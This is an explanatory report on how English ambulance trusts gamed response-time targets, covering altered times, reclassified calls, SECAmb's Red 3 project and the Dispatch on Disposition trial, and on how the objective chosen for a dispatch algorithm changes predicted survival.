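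The inspectors estimated that the most dramatic alterations raised a trust's performance by at most 6 percentage points. Public Finance's *Ambulance trusts fudge response data* (2003) gives the range as 2% to 6%, and lists loose guidelines and a poor understanding of software among the causes. Bevan and Hamblin compare this with improvements of up to 20 percentage points since 1999 and conclude that most of the gain was real. The 20-point figure probably refers to England as a whole, since London alone gained much more. About two thirds of trusts showed no sign of these alterations, so the alterations should account for even less of the national improvement than 6 points.

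For an individual trust, though, 6 points could decide whether it met the target. A trust that reached 70% of its category A calls in time could report 76% and pass. The false figure could then harm later patients by hiding the need for more crews.

### After the first warning

In Hansard (2003), the health minister Rosie Winterton accepted that services sometimes recorded response times inconsistently, promised to standardise procedures and said that the government would not tolerate deliberate misreporting.

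Three years later, whistle-blowers at one trust contacted the NHS counter-fraud service. A Department of Health audit then found that six of 31 trusts had failed to record their response times to the most serious calls accurately. Some had started the clock late. Others had not synchronised control-room clocks with those the paramedics used, which could make a response look either slower or faster. The Independent's *Ambulance trusts 'reported 999 response times incorrectly'* reports that the government promised to change control-room systems. 4NI's *ambulance response times wrong* reports that ministers also asked the trusts to consider disciplinary action.

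The figure of about ten trusts in 2003 came from a statistical search for altered times, while the figure of six in 2006 came from an audit that also covered late clock starts and badly set clocks. The two figures measure different things, so the fall between them is not good evidence of progress.

Wiltshire provides better evidence of how little had changed. Auditors found that between April 2005 and July 2006, control-room staff there had manually changed the response times of nearly 600 category A calls and nearly 90 category B calls. The 2003 inspection had already identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders, and the service had changed its leadership at least twice since then, so it is hard to blame a few dishonest individuals. The auditors pointed instead to a system in which managers' jobs depended on the target and staff could easily change the data.

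### Moving calls between categories

Changing a call's category can help a trust meet its target just as effectively as changing the call's recorded response time. Suppose that a trust has 100 category A calls and reaches 65 of them within eight minutes. If staff later move 14 of the late calls into category B, the trust has reached 65 of 86, or 76%. Alternatively, the control room could put 40 less serious calls into category A, choosing callers who live near a free ambulance. If crews reach all 40 in time, the trust has reached 105 of 140, or 75%. In both cases the trust meets the 75% target, but its ambulances reach the original 100 patients no faster.

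Each English ambulance trust could decide for itself which calls counted as category A, which left plenty of room for reclassification. According to Bevan and Hamblin, the share of emergency calls in category A varied fivefold between trusts, and the variation persisted from 2001 to 2005. Regional differences in how often callers had life-threatening emergencies are very unlikely to explain a gap that large. But the variation doesn't prove gaming, because a cautious trust might classify every call about chest pain as life-threatening while another might ask more questions first. Whatever the reason, trusts were applying the same target to quite different groups of patients, which makes a ranking of the trusts unreliable.

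Staff at many trusts alleged to the inspectors that control rooms put calls into category A if they expected to reach them within eight minutes and into B or C if they did not, or that somebody changed the category once the job was over. The inspectors found hard evidence of this at only one trust, which then ended the practice. The 2006 audit also found that some organisations had changed a call's urgency afterwards to fit the response time they had achieved. Nobody seems to have established how common this was across the country.

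Proof was scarce partly because a control room often has good grounds for changing a category, for example when a caller reports that an unconscious patient has woken up. An auditor who sees only that a call moved from A to B cannot tell whether the patient improved or the ambulance was late. The auditor would also need to know when the category changed, who changed it and what they had learned about the patient by then.

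The two practices that staff described would also affect patients very differently. If somebody changes the category after the crew has arrived, the patient's care stays the same. But if a control room classes a heart attack in a remote village as category B because no ambulance can get there within eight minutes, the patient may lose his place to somebody nearby with a less serious problem. The inspectors' evidence does not show how often that happened or whether it harmed anyone.

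Reclassification also weakens the calculation that most of England's improvement was real, because subtracting 6 points from 20 corrects for the estimated effect of altered times but not for changed categories or late clock starts. Bevan and Hamblin were more troubled by those two problems than by the altered times. However, auditors in Wales analysed 471,000 emergency calls and found that using the English categories would have given Wales only 0.6% more category A calls. A difference in the official categories therefore cannot explain why England did so much better, though the analysis reveals little about how individual English trusts used them.

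### Late calls that do not count

Ambulance contracts in the United States can produce a similar effect through exemptions. An exemption lets a company leave a late response out of the calculation if something outside its control caused the delay, such as a severe storm or a sudden surge in calls. Suppose a contract requires a company to reach 90% of calls on time, and the company reaches 880 out of 1,000, or 88%. If the local authority exempts 30 of the 120 late calls, the result becomes 880 out of 970, or 90.7%, and the company meets the target.

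There is a good argument for exemptions, because a company shouldn't have to pay a penalty when a blizzard closes the roads, and without them it might charge much more for taking on the risk. But patients still wait during storms and surges in demand, which is when a community most needs to know how its ambulance service copes. A company also has a financial reason to claim as many exemptions as it can. The simplest answer is to publish both figures, using the 90.7% to decide on penalties and the 88% to describe the service.

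### The South East Coast project

A decade after the English inspections, a change SECAmb made to its dispatch software automatically recategorised thousands of calls. By then, English services divided their most serious calls into Red 1, which included cardiac arrests, and Red 2, which included strokes and fits. They had to reach 75% of these calls within eight minutes. Less urgent calls were Green, and Green 2 calls had a 30-minute limit.

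SECAmb answered 999 calls and also ran the local NHS 111 service, a telephone line for people who need medical help but do not think it is a 999 emergency. If a 111 call-taker's questions showed that somebody needed an ambulance, the service passed the call to the 999 control room. National standards gave the 111 service three minutes to check the decision with a clinician first. The control room was then supposed to send an ambulance without triaging the patient again.

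By the winter of 2014–15, the trust was struggling. *Patient Impact Review* (Carson, 2016) records 1,035 Red 1 calls in November 2014, up from 468 a year earlier. NHS England's *A report and recommendations following a review of a project* (Elliott, 2015) reports that calls from 111 were also increasing, and that delays in handing patients over to hospitals in December had risen by half in a year.

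On 20 December, the trust began to put Red 2 calls from 111 into a holding queue and relabel them Red 3. A paramedic or clinical supervisor then had up to 10 minutes to ring the caller back and decide whether the patient needed an ambulance. If no clinician was free, an alarm sounded after 10 minutes and the call went forward for dispatch. Green 2 calls became Green 5 and could wait an extra 20 minutes. Nobody told the 111 call-takers, although they worked for the same trust.

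The new label also changed when the response-time clock started. In the data that Carson analysed, the clock for a Red 3 call started 10 minutes after the call entered the queue, one minute after its category changed or when a dispatcher assigned a vehicle, whichever came first. The original clock for a Red 2 call started no later than 60 seconds after the call connected. Suppose that a call connects and enters the queue at 12:00, nobody rings back, a dispatcher assigns an ambulance at 12:10 and it arrives at 12:17. The response time is at least 16 minutes by the original clock, which is well over the target, but 7 minutes by the Red 3 clock, which meets it.

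The trust's chief executive, Paul Sutton, said the aim was to get help promptly to the most seriously ill patients, according to BBC News' *South East Coast Ambulance 'failure' over NHS 111 calls*. That is plausible, and asking a clinician to check doubtful calls is a sensible way to free up ambulances. NHS England itself later tested extra time for triage. In Yorkshire, from March 2016, the clock for a Red 2 call could start as late as 240 seconds after connection, but NHS England published the different start times and warned that the results were not comparable. With national permission, English control rooms can now also hold some Category 2 calls for a clinician to review. SECAmb had no such permission, and because it started the clock later, its figures could look better even when the clinician never rang.

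The trust's ordinary controls did little to stop the project. Elliott found that the chief executive was one of its sponsors, that the group running it did not report to any board committee and that the board's minutes never mentioned it. Three days after the project started, a clinical supervisor raised concerns with the head of compliance, who was told it would end in early January and did not pursue the matter. On 3 February, the local commissioners, the NHS bodies that pay for ambulance services, asked why the trust had labelled a serious incident "Red 3", a category they did not recognise. Two weeks later, a whistle-blower sent an anonymous email, and the trust suspended the project on 24 February at the commissioners' request.

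The regulator, Monitor, said it had reasonable grounds to suspect that the trust had breached its licence. In a later review, the consultancy Deloitte blamed fundamental failings in governance, and the chairman resigned, according to BBC News' *'Fundamental failings' led to Secamb ambulance delays*. NHS England and NHS Improvement did not confirm that the trust had kept its promises to the regulator until *Removal of enforcement undertakings and additional licence condition* (2020).

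### How many patients waited, and did it harm them?

Elliott reports that 111 transferred 26,000 calls to 999 while the project was running. This is the number most often cited for the project, but it is not the number of calls that waited in the new queue. Brighton and Hove News, for example, reported that the trial had delayed up to 26,000 calls. Carson puts 9,616 Red 2 calls and 10,989 Green 2 calls in the project, a total of 20,605, and not all of these patients waited the extra 10 or 20 minutes. A different count in the same review gives 10,855 and 13,472 calls from 111 in the two categories, which casts doubt on the quality of the records.

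Carson measured the delay by comparing calls from 111 with calls made directly to 999, using only calls that kept the same priority throughout and had usable times. For patients with an eight-minute limit, the median time from the call reaching the control room to an ambulance being alerted was 6 minutes 9 seconds for calls from 111 and 55 seconds for direct calls. For the 30-minute limit, the medians were 13 minutes 31 seconds and 1 minute 10 seconds.

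Carson attributed only part of this difference to the project, because calls from 111 took longer even when the trust had no specialist paramedics on duty to ring patients back. The table shows the figures for the eight-minute calls.

| Specialist paramedics on duty | Median wait for an ambulance alert, calls from 111 | Wait exceeded by a quarter of calls from 111 | Median wait, direct 999 calls |
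|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4:43 | 9:06 | 0:52 |
| One | 6:54 | 10:07 | 0:57 |
| Two | 7:23 | 10:05 | 0:59 |

On Carson's reading, the second triage added about two minutes and the other 4 minutes 43 seconds had nothing to do with the paramedics' work, but the project may still have caused that further delay. If the queue was still switched on when no paramedic was available, calls would have waited in it until the alarm sounded. With nobody on duty, a quarter of the calls waited more than nine minutes, as you would expect if that was happening. Calls from 111 had also been through triage already, so they should have been quicker to dispatch than direct calls. The project could therefore have caused most of the five-minute difference. Comparing these figures with those from before the project would have helped to settle this, but the trust had no record of the initial priority of earlier 111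 calls.

The project helped some patients. Clinicians upgraded nine Red 2 calls to Red 1, because the patients were probably in cardiac arrest or close to it, and moved 80 Green calls up to Red 2. They also dealt with 1,486 Red 2 and 2,793 Green 2 calls by telephone, which left more ambulances for other people. But about two thirds of the Red 2 calls in the project stayed in Red 2, so the second assessment didn't change the priority of most patients in that group, though some may have had useful advice while they waited.

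The commissioners searched the trust's records and found 25 incidents connected with the project. Seven appeared to meet the NHS definition of a serious incident, but the trust had identified only two. Neither the 25 nor the seven is a count of patients harmed by the project. Carson's list of the 25 includes a member of staff who caught flu and a caller who swore at a call-taker. Five patients in the seven serious cases died, but Carson did not attribute any of the deaths to the project.

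One of the seven cases involved a patient with stroke symptoms. The call should never have been in the queue, but it waited there for 11 minutes before a dispatcher sent an ambulance. A hospital scan later showed too much permanent damage to treat with clot-dissolving drugs, and Carson could not determine whether the delay had made a difference. This was the only case in which the review could not rule out harm from the project.

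In another case, a patient with severe breathing difficulties waited six minutes in the queue, during which the control room sent an available ambulance to somebody else. The patient's heart stopped 24 minutes after the call reached the control room, and a crew arrived five minutes later but could not revive the patient. Carson concluded that the delay made no difference to the outcome, but the published summary does not explain why. Patients in the Scottish study were far more likely to survive a cardiac arrest if a crew was already with them. That makes Carson's conclusion less certain, though it doesn't show that an earlier ambulance would have saved this patient.

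In a third case, nobody rang back, so the patient had the delay that the project introduced without the clinical advice that was supposed to justify it. The control room allocated an ambulance 10 minutes after the call entered the queue, and the ambulance took another 25 minutes to arrive while a relative performed resuscitation alone. NHS England thought that the second triage might have helped, because a clinician could have upgraded the call to Red 1, but that the patient would probably have died anyway.

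Much less is known about the thousands of other patients. Ambulance services don't routinely learn whether the people they take to hospital survive, so Carson could not properly compare deaths. The review team looked at the dispatch records of the longest waits, including 71 eight-minute calls from 111 that had waited more than 18 minutes, and found no evidence of harm. But those 71 were only about 1% of the eight-minute calls from 111 in the analysis, and a dispatch record usually ends long before the outcome is known. HSJ, a magazine for NHS managers, pointed out that the review had examined only a small percentage of the delayed cases for harm. The team also dropped its plan to interview patients, partly because so much time had passed and partly to avoid distressing families.

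The review also relied on people coming forward. MPs, patient groups and council committees reported no cases of harm, despite heavy media coverage. This makes many obvious disasters unlikely, but a family might not know that their call had waited in a special queue, or that a few extra minutes could have mattered.

When the review came out, the trust's acting chief executive said it had looked at 185,000 calls and identified no evidence of harm, according to SECAmb. That figure was roughly all the 111 and 999 calls in the data for the period. Most of those calls had never been in the project, and nobody had followed up all 185,000 patients. Carson concluded more cautiously that the review found no evidence of harm but could not completely exclude it.

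## Ambulances sent to meet the target rather than the need

A response-time target can distort an ambulance service even when its records are accurate. A control room may send a vehicle that arrives in seven minutes but cannot give the patient what they need, or one that somebody else needs more. These decisions change who gets help and how soon, so they could harm patients more directly than falsified times. There is good evidence that control rooms used some of these practices but limited evidence for others, and very little of it concerns what happened to the patients.

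### Dispatch before triage

English control rooms had 60 seconds before the clock started on a Red 2 call, which was rarely enough to find out what was wrong. Turner and colleagues found that call-takers at the South Western service had finished triage within a minute for only 5% of Red 2 calls, and within four minutes for 72%. A dispatcher who waited for triage to finish could therefore use up much of the eight minutes allowed. Dispatchers were more likely to meet the target if they sent a vehicle at once, or sent several and cancelled all but the first to arrive.

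In NHS England's *Clinical review of ambulance responses in England* (2015), Keith Willett, the organisation's director of acute care, described both practices as widely recognised. He added that control rooms repeatedly diverted crews from one call to another to try to meet the time standards. NHS England's *New ambulance service standards announced* (2017) says that three or even four vehicles might go to the same call. Bruce Keogh, NHS England's medical director, wrote in *Ambulance Response Programme* (2017), a letter to the health secretary, that control rooms stood down one in four of the ambulances they sent before it reached the scene.

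We can treat early and multiple dispatch as documented, since the organisation responsible for the system acknowledged them. The figure of one in four is weaker evidence about the target, because Keogh was arguing for a change in the rules and did not explain the calculation, and because some cancellations are sensible, for example when a closer ambulance becomes free. But cancelled journeys can still delay help for other patients. If a control room sends its three nearest ambulances to a man who has fainted, a woman with chest pain who rings a minute later may have to wait for a fourth.

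Early dispatch could also improve the figures by changing how calls were categorised. NHS South, Central and West's *Ambulance Response Programme (ARP) Impact Assessment* explains that if a crew arrived before the call-taker had finished triage, the call automatically went into Red 2, the category for potentially life-threatening calls. A quick visit to somebody with a minor problem could then count as a success in that category, whether or not anyone intended it.

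### Driving with lights and sirens

Sending three vehicles to one patient usually means three emergency journeys, each with some risk to the crew and to other people on the road. Brown and colleagues (2000) measured how much time lights and sirens save in Syracuse, New York. An observer rode along on 32 emergency responses, then retraced each route in an identical ambulance without lights and sirens, at the same time of day and on the same day of the week. The emergency journeys were 1 minute 46 seconds faster on average, but individual journeys ranged from about seven minutes faster to three and a half minutes slower. Ho and Lindquist (2001) found a larger average saving, 3.6 minutes, on 67 rural journeys.

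Those minutes matter in a cardiac arrest, but few patients are that ill. NAEMT, an American association of ambulance staff, says 6.9% of US ambulance patients need a potentially lifesaving intervention. If crews drove to 100 typical patients with lights and sirens, they would take the extra risk about 93 times for someone who did not need such treatment. Since nobody can identify the other seven with certainty over the telephone, this supports better triage rather than giving up sirens.

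The journey to hospital involves a similar trade-off. *Driving the ambulance*, a 2021 review, concludes that services should weigh time saved on the road against safety and against how well a crew can treat a patient in a fast-moving vehicle. It also suggests that crews could save time at the scene and then drive more slowly, but this is untested. These studies also don't show how many crashes response-time targets cause. Estimating that would require the crash rate for emergency journeys and the number of extra journeys that services make because of the target.

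### A car that stops the clock

Before England changed its rules in 2017, the eight-minute clock for a Red 2 patient stopped when the first responder arrived, even if that responder was on a motorbike. Any further wait for an ambulance that could take the patient to hospital did not count towards that target. NHS England estimated that such "hidden waits" affected one in four patients who needed hospital treatment, or more than a million people a year.

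The separate 19-minute standard for transport could fail to expose these waits because it required only a vehicle "capable" of carrying the patient. NHS England reported that some services had counted cars because a car could carry a patient in theory. Cars also let a service put more responders on the road for the same money, and according to NHS South, Central and West, some services invested heavily in them to meet the eight-minute standard.

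A lone paramedic can use a defibrillator, relieve pain or establish that the patient can stay at home, which saves an ambulance journey. The problem arises when a control room sends a car mainly to stop the clock, or gives the ambulance that should follow a low priority because the clock has already stopped. In *Considering the implications of changing ambulance response time targets* (Gregory and Flaherty, 2015), Pete Gregory argues that managers had less reason to send an ambulance as back-up when it could stop the clock on another call. Gregory mentions anecdotes and criticism from coroners about lone responders left for long periods with very sick patients, but doesn't say how often this happened. Martin Flaherty, replying for the ambulance chief executives, defends their plan to relax the target and agrees that crews were rushing to many patients who could safely wait 19 minutes.

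*Reducing Time to First on Scene* reports that volunteer responders met the time targets on a larger share of the calls they attended than ambulance crews did. The gap was widest from 4pm to 6pm, when the volunteers' average response time was 7 minutes 27 seconds shorter. In a cardiac arrest, a volunteer with a defibrillator who arrives that much sooner may save a life. If the patient has a broken hip, the volunteer can offer comfort and basic care, but the improvement in the recorded response time greatly overstates the benefit.

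For the most urgent calls, England now publishes average response times for both the first arrival and the vehicle that takes the patient to hospital. In July 2026 these were 8 minutes and 9 minutes 41 seconds (NHS England, *Statistical Note*, 2026).

### What ambulance staff described

In *Treating the clock and not the patient*, Price (2006) reports interviews from late 2003 with 20 experienced paramedics, who described what these practices were like for crews. They worked from nine stations around one English hospital, in an area with a scattered rural population. Some had waited in a car for an hour or more for an ambulance to join them, sometimes with dying patients. They also said that cars lacked the equipment needed to give clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks, a treatment the government was promoting at the time.

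The paramedics were just as critical of "standby", in which crews wait in their vehicles where managers expect calls. They described ambulances passing each other on the way to different standby points, and shifts in which a crew drove hundreds of miles without answering a call. Long hours parked caused back pain and took away the crew-room time when colleagues could help one another after a distressing job.

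Price was mainly studying attitudes to the clot-dissolving drugs, and the list of interview topics did not include response-time targets. The paramedics raised the subject themselves, which suggests that it mattered to them, but Price did not ask all 20 the same set of questions about targets. Price chose paramedics from every station in the area and with a range of experience, but 20 people are too few to show how common hour-long waits were in England. The study also relied on the paramedics' memories rather than dispatch records.

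*Performance measurement and the UK emergency ambulance service* (Wankhade, 2011) is a study of a whole organisation, a large ambulance trust in the north of England, between 2006 and 2008. It draws on 72 interviews with directors, managers, front-line staff and four outside experts, and on about 150 hours of observation in meetings, control rooms, stations and with crews. The trust had a deliberate policy of sending a car first. In 2008, the response clock was changed to start when the call connected. The trust then began sending crews as soon as a category A call came in, before the crews knew anything about the problem or whether the scene might be dangerous. A training manager said that training was one of the first things the trust sacrificed to meet its targets.

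Wankhade could compare what people said with what they did, and some of the managers admitted to practices that reflected badly on their own trust. But they also wanted more money and had reason to blame the target. One director said the earlier clock start would cost the trust £25–30 million, because it would have to improve performance by about 18% and every 2% cost around £1.5 million, but those figures come to only £13.5 million. Wankhade also did not measure patient outcomes, and studied only one trust, so the study cannot establish how widespread the practices were.

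The pressure could continue after a crew arrived. In *Qualitative study of paramedics' experiences of managing seizures*, paramedics said they felt pushed to spend only a short time at the scene because their services were struggling to meet the eight-minute target. This left them less time to watch a patient recover or find out about their medical history, so they had fewer alternatives to taking the patient to hospital.

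### Remote callers and late calls

When a target is a percentage of calls reached in time, a difficult call counts no more than an easy one. Suppose a service gets 100 category A calls a week, 85 from a town and 15 from distant villages. If it keeps all its ambulances in the town and reaches 76 of the 85 callers there within eight minutes, it meets the 75% target even if it reaches none of the villagers in time. Moving one ambulance to the villages might gain five successes there and lose ten in the town, lowering the service's score to 71%. The move could still be right if the villagers would otherwise wait 40 minutes.

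Price's paramedics alleged that managers chose standby points in this way, favouring populated areas where crews could meet the target. This is plausible, but nobody in these studies measured how much longer rural patients waited because of it, and a service would keep most of its ambulances near most of its callers even without a target. Keogh promised in his letter that the reforms would significantly reduce the differences between rural and urban response times. Turner and colleagues found that the slowest responses in very rural areas improved in two of the three services that tried the new call categories, but that waits were often longer in urban areas than elsewhere.

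Once a call has passed eight minutes, reaching the patient no longer helps the service meet the target. A dispatcher might have one free ambulance and two equally ill patients. The first has waited nine minutes, while the second rang two minutes ago and is five minutes away. The ambulance can meet the target only by going to the second patient. If similar calls keep coming in, the first patient could be passed over several times.

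The incentive is clear, but the evidence that dispatchers acted on it is indirect. Willett's letter confirms that crews chased time standards from call to call, and NHS South, Central and West concluded that the targets did not encourage services to focus on the longest waits. Neither source reports how often dispatchers passed over a call because it was late. Long waits also have a simpler cause, too few ambulances for the number of calls.

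### The Dispatch on Disposition trial

The best evidence that the clock rule itself wasted ambulances comes from an English trial called Dispatch on Disposition. The name refers to deciding what a patient needs, the "disposition" reached at the end of triage, before sending a vehicle. For every call except Red 1, the trial allowed up to 180 seconds, instead of 60, before the clock started. To avoid delaying help for cardiac arrests, call-takers began with three questions about consciousness and breathing, and the control room sent help immediately if the answers suggested the patient was dying.

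London and South Western started the pilot in February 2015, and North East, South Central, West Midlands and Yorkshire joined that October. East of England, East Midlands, North West and South East Coast kept the 60-second limit as control services. Turner and colleagues compared weekly figures from October 2014 to April 2016, adjusting for season, number of calls and ambulance hours lost at hospitals. Their main analysis left out London, which was making other large changes, and South Western, which changed its time limit several times. The table shows how the other four pilot services changed relative to the controls. Green 2 calls were less urgent than Red 1 and Red 2 calls.

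| Measure | Red 1 | Red 2 | Green 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share reached within 8 minutes of the clock start | No clear change | Up 6.6 percentage points | Not reported |
| Median time from connection to assigning a vehicle | Up 12 seconds | Up 1 minute at first, then down slightly each week | Up 4 minutes 48 seconds |
| Median time from connection to arrival | No clear change | No clear change | Up 2 minutes 29 seconds |
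| 95th percentile of time from connection to arrival | Down 9 seconds a week | Down 2 minutes 47 seconds at first, then 8 seconds a week | No clear change |
| Service's own vehicles assigned per 100 incidents | Down 10 | Down 6 | Down 12 |

The 6.6-point rise (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 9.8) is the best-known result, but it's hard to interpret because the later clock start could by itself cut a recorded response time by up to two minutes. Turner and colleagues regard the gain as real because the pilot services held vehicles back during the extra time, while the control services could get theirs moving before the clock started. Their account of what crews had to do is fair, but it doesn't mean that patients got help sooner.

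Fewer crews in the pilot services arrived before triage had finished, so those services lost some of their automatic Red 2 successes, which makes their gain more impressive. But the comparison with the control services may exaggerate that gain. South East Coast, one of the controls, was running its Red 3 project for nine weeks of the period before the trial. If late clock starts had improved its figures in those weeks, the control services would have appeared to get worse afterwards.

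Times measured from when the call connects are not affected by changes to when the target's clock starts. In the pilot services, dispatchers initially took about a minute longer to assign a vehicle to a typical Red 2 call, but the typical patient waited no longer for it to arrive, and the slowest responses became almost three minutes faster. Rushing to assign a vehicle within 60 seconds had apparently not helped the typical patient. The most likely explanation is that fewer ambulances were out on journeys that dispatchers would soon cancel, so a suitable one was more often free nearby.

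To estimate the national effect, Turner and colleagues multiplied the reduction in vehicles per incident by the number of incidents in England each week. This gave 357 vehicle responses freed for Red 1, 3,900 for Red 2 and 5,986 for Green 2, a total of 10,243 a week. NHS South, Central and West points out that the total adds together small fractions of a vehicle from each incident and cannot be converted into hours of ambulance time. Nor is it a count of extra ambulances or additional patients treated. The number of vehicles that reached patients fell much less than the number assigned, and for Red 2 it did not fall at all. Most of the saving therefore came from journeys that control rooms would have cancelled anyway, some perhaps within a minute or two.

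In a staff survey, 64.5% of the road staff who answered the question thought that control rooms were standing them down less often, while 35.5% thought it was happening more. A few respondents called the trial just another way of manipulating the figures. The trial did not increase the share of calls that clinicians settled by telephone, although that was one of its aims.

The typical wait for Green 2 patients, who included people with drug overdoses and possible hip fractures, grew by about two and a half minutes. South Western also tried a 300-second limit, but some of the benefits began to reverse and its slowest Red 2 responses got longer. Even so, NHS England (2016) relayed an expert group's recommendation to extend the trial to every English service, and the remaining services joined that October.

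### Fewer wasted journeys, but no count of lives saved

During the trial, the services checked incident reports and audited calls for signs of harm. They attributed no serious incidents to the longer assessments, and blamed the one delay they investigated on a call-taker's actions. This is weak evidence about deaths, because services can overlook serious incidents, as SECAmb did in its Red 3 project. The trial also did not follow patients through hospital, and Turner and colleagues call the lack of a detailed assessment of outcomes a major limitation. A freed ambulance saves a life only if it reaches somebody whose survival depends on the time gained, and the trial did not measure how often that happened.

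Keogh nevertheless wrote that the wider reforms could save up to 250 lives a year. The estimate comes from London, where the three opening questions cut the average time to identify a suspected cardiac arrest from 65 seconds to 35. Turner and colleagues assumed that responding 30 seconds sooner would raise the number of survivors by 12%. England has 2,269 survivors a year, so this would mean 272 more, which they elsewhere round down to 250. Keogh's letter describes ambulances reaching these patients 30 seconds faster, but the London audit measured how quickly control rooms recognised an arrest and assigned a vehicle, not how quickly it arrived. The questions may well save lives, but the estimate is a projection, and the benefit would come from recognising cardiac arrests sooner, not from cutting wasted journeys.

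### Queues outside hospitals

A hospital's target can also keep ambulances away from patients. English emergency departments had to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours of arrival. If a hospital starts counting only when its staff accept a patient, it can protect its results by leaving the patient in the ambulance. A patient might wait 45 minutes outside and then spend 3 hours 50 minutes in the department. The hospital would meet its target even though the visit lasted 4 hours 35 minutes, and the ambulance would be unavailable for the first 45 minutes. If another patient waited longer for an ambulance as a result, the slower response would count against the ambulance service.

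Wankhade reports that inspectors raised serious concerns about handovers in 2003, suggests that the four-hour target was sometimes to blame, and describes noticing the same problem while travelling with crews. But an observer who sees a queue of ambulances cannot easily tell whether the hospital is delaying handovers to meet the target or has run out of space. Although the queues are well documented, the claim that hospitals deliberately caused them is closer to an allegation.

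Crowding probably explains much of the delay. In *The Association Between Access Block And Ambulance Ramping*, Yoon, Boyle and colleagues studied 25 hospitals in Queensland, Australia. They found that slow handovers were associated with longer ambulance response times and with access block, in which emergency patients cannot move to a ward because no bed is free. A four-hour target can give a crowded hospital a reason to make patients wait in ambulances instead of in its own department, although the target does not create the bed shortage.

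In England, NHS Providers' *NHS Activity Tracker* (2025) reports an average handover time of 25 minutes 39 seconds in July 2025, well above the 15-minute standard even in summer. Turner and colleagues calculated that ambulances lost 606,000 hours in hospital queues in 2016, the equivalent of about 69 ambulances parked day and night all year.

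## What dispatch algorithms are told to optimize

A dispatch program ranks ambulances by its objective function, the quantity it is designed to maximize or minimize, so it cannot ignore an eight-minute target when a patient plainly needs something else, as a human dispatcher can. Programs can assign ambulances to patients differently depending on whether they are designed to reach the most calls within eight minutes, minimize the average wait or save the most lives. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from simulations, which can compare response times and predicted survival but cannot show what happened to real patients.

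### How a program chooses an ambulance

Control rooms usually send the closest available ambulance. Hua and Zaman (2020), in *Optimal Dispatch in Emergency Service System via Reinforcement Learning*, call this rule myopic because it ignores later callers. Suppose one free ambulance is 4 minutes from a patient but is the only one near a busy district, while another is 6 minutes away and has others around it. The next caller's expected wait would be 9 minutes if the first ambulance is sent and 5 if the second is. The closest-ambulance rule would send the first, even though the two patients' total expected wait would then be 13 minutes instead of 11.

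A program that looks ahead needs a description of the current situation, known as the state. In Hua and Zaman's model, the state is the location of the new call and a list of which ambulances are free. The possible actions are to send any one of the free ambulances, and a dispatch policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The best policy sends the ambulance *a* for which this sum is smallest:

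t(a) + V(a)

Here t(a) is the ambulance's response time to the current patient, and V(a) is the expected delay for later patients because that ambulance is busy. In the example, V is 9 minutes for the first ambulance and 5 for the second.

V is hard to calculate because it depends on every call that might follow. With 100 possible call locations and 20 ambulances, each either free or busy, there are about 105 million states. Hua and Zaman reduce this to about a million by assigning a value only to each combination of free and busy ambulances just after a decision. They estimate those values by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error. The program works through simulated calls, compares the value it predicted after each decision with what followed, and adjusts the prediction slightly. In their experiments, the learned policy did better than the closest-ambulance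 rule.

A second decision is where to send a crew that has finished a job. The crew can go to a patient in the queue or, if nobody is waiting, be redeployed to a place where the next call is likely. *Optimization-based Operation of an Ambulance Fleet* (Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento, 2022) points out that many models return the ambulance to its home station, even if another station needs it much more.

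Researchers test dispatch policies by running each one on the same simulated calls. *Management and Visualization Tools for Emergency Medical Services* (Guigues, Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator that follows every emergency from the call until the ambulance is ready again. It records how long the patient waited, how long the crew spent at the scene, which hospital the patient went to, how long the handover took and whether the ambulance needed cleaning. It also calculates a penalized wait, which can give a minute more weight in some types of emergency than in others.

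The results depend on what the simulation leaves out. Hua and Zaman assume that an outside provider takes any call that arrives when every ambulance is busy, so the average excludes those calls. If half a service's fleet is queuing outside hospitals, those calls could matter most. Ingolfsson, Budge and Erkut (2006) warn in *Optimal Ambulance Location with Random Delays and Travel Times* that models that leave out the delay before an ambulance sets off can severely overestimate coverage, the share of calls ambulances can reach within the threshold.

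### Three objectives and three answers

Most dispatch models use one of three objectives. For *n* calls with response times t₁ to tₙ and a threshold T, they are:

- Coverage: maximize (number of calls with t ≤ T) / n
- Mean response time: minimize (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / n
- Expected survival: maximize (s(t₁) + s(t₂) + … + s(tₙ)) / n

In the third, s(t) is a survival function, such as the Ontario curve for cardiac arrest.

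The table applies all three to two patients in cardiac arrest, with an eight-minute threshold and three invented policies.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response times (minutes) | 7.5 and 7.5 | 4 and 9 | 2 and 12 |
| Share within 8 minutes | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Mean response time (minutes) | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Each patient's chance of survival | 6.6% and 6.6% | 15.1% and 4.6% | 23.1% and 2.1% |
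| Average survival | 6.6% | 9.8% | 12.6% |

Each objective selects a different policy. Policy A has a perfect score on the eight-minute target but the lowest survival of the three. For 1,000 such pairs of patients, the Ontario curve predicts 133 survivors under A, 197 under B and 252 under C. These numbers are probably too high, because the curve overpredicted survival in Ontario itself, but halving every percentage would leave the policies in the same order.

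Policy B does better than A because survival falls fastest in the first few minutes. Shortening one response from 7.5 minutes to 4 adds 8.5 percentage points to that patient's chance of survival, while lengthening the other from 7.5 to 9 takes away only 2.1. For the same reason, responses of 2 and 12 minutes would give an average survival of 12.6%, compared with 7.5% for two responses of 7 minutes, although the mean response time is the same.

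A survival objective therefore favours unequal service whenever a slower response for one patient allows a very quick one for another. If chance decides who gets the slow response, everyone is more likely to survive under C than under A. But the objective also allows the slow response to go to the same remote village every time, and people there would then be about a third as likely to survive under C as under A.

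### How many lives the choice of objective costs

Erkut and colleagues compared the three objectives using data from Edmonton, Canada. Their program chose sites for 1 to 16 ambulance stations from 16 candidates, to serve urgent calls from 180 points in the city. They found the best sites for each objective, then used the same model of a working ambulance service to predict how many patients would survive. Choosing sites for coverage resulted in up to 7.7% fewer predicted survivors than choosing them for survival, and choosing them for the shortest average journey resulted in up to 23.5% fewer.

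When the objective was coverage, going from eight stations to nine lowered the predicted number of survivors. This can happen when a program moves ambulances away from busy areas to bring distant calls just inside the threshold. Thirteen stations covered the whole city, so a fourteenth had no value under that objective, although it would have raised survival. Minimizing the average response time treats a 20-minute response as twice as bad as a 10-minute one, though the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest is small in both cases. The program could therefore shorten very long journeys by lengthening very short ones. Minimizing the average did better than coverage in the two-patient example and worse in Edmonton, so neither is reliably the better proxy for survival.

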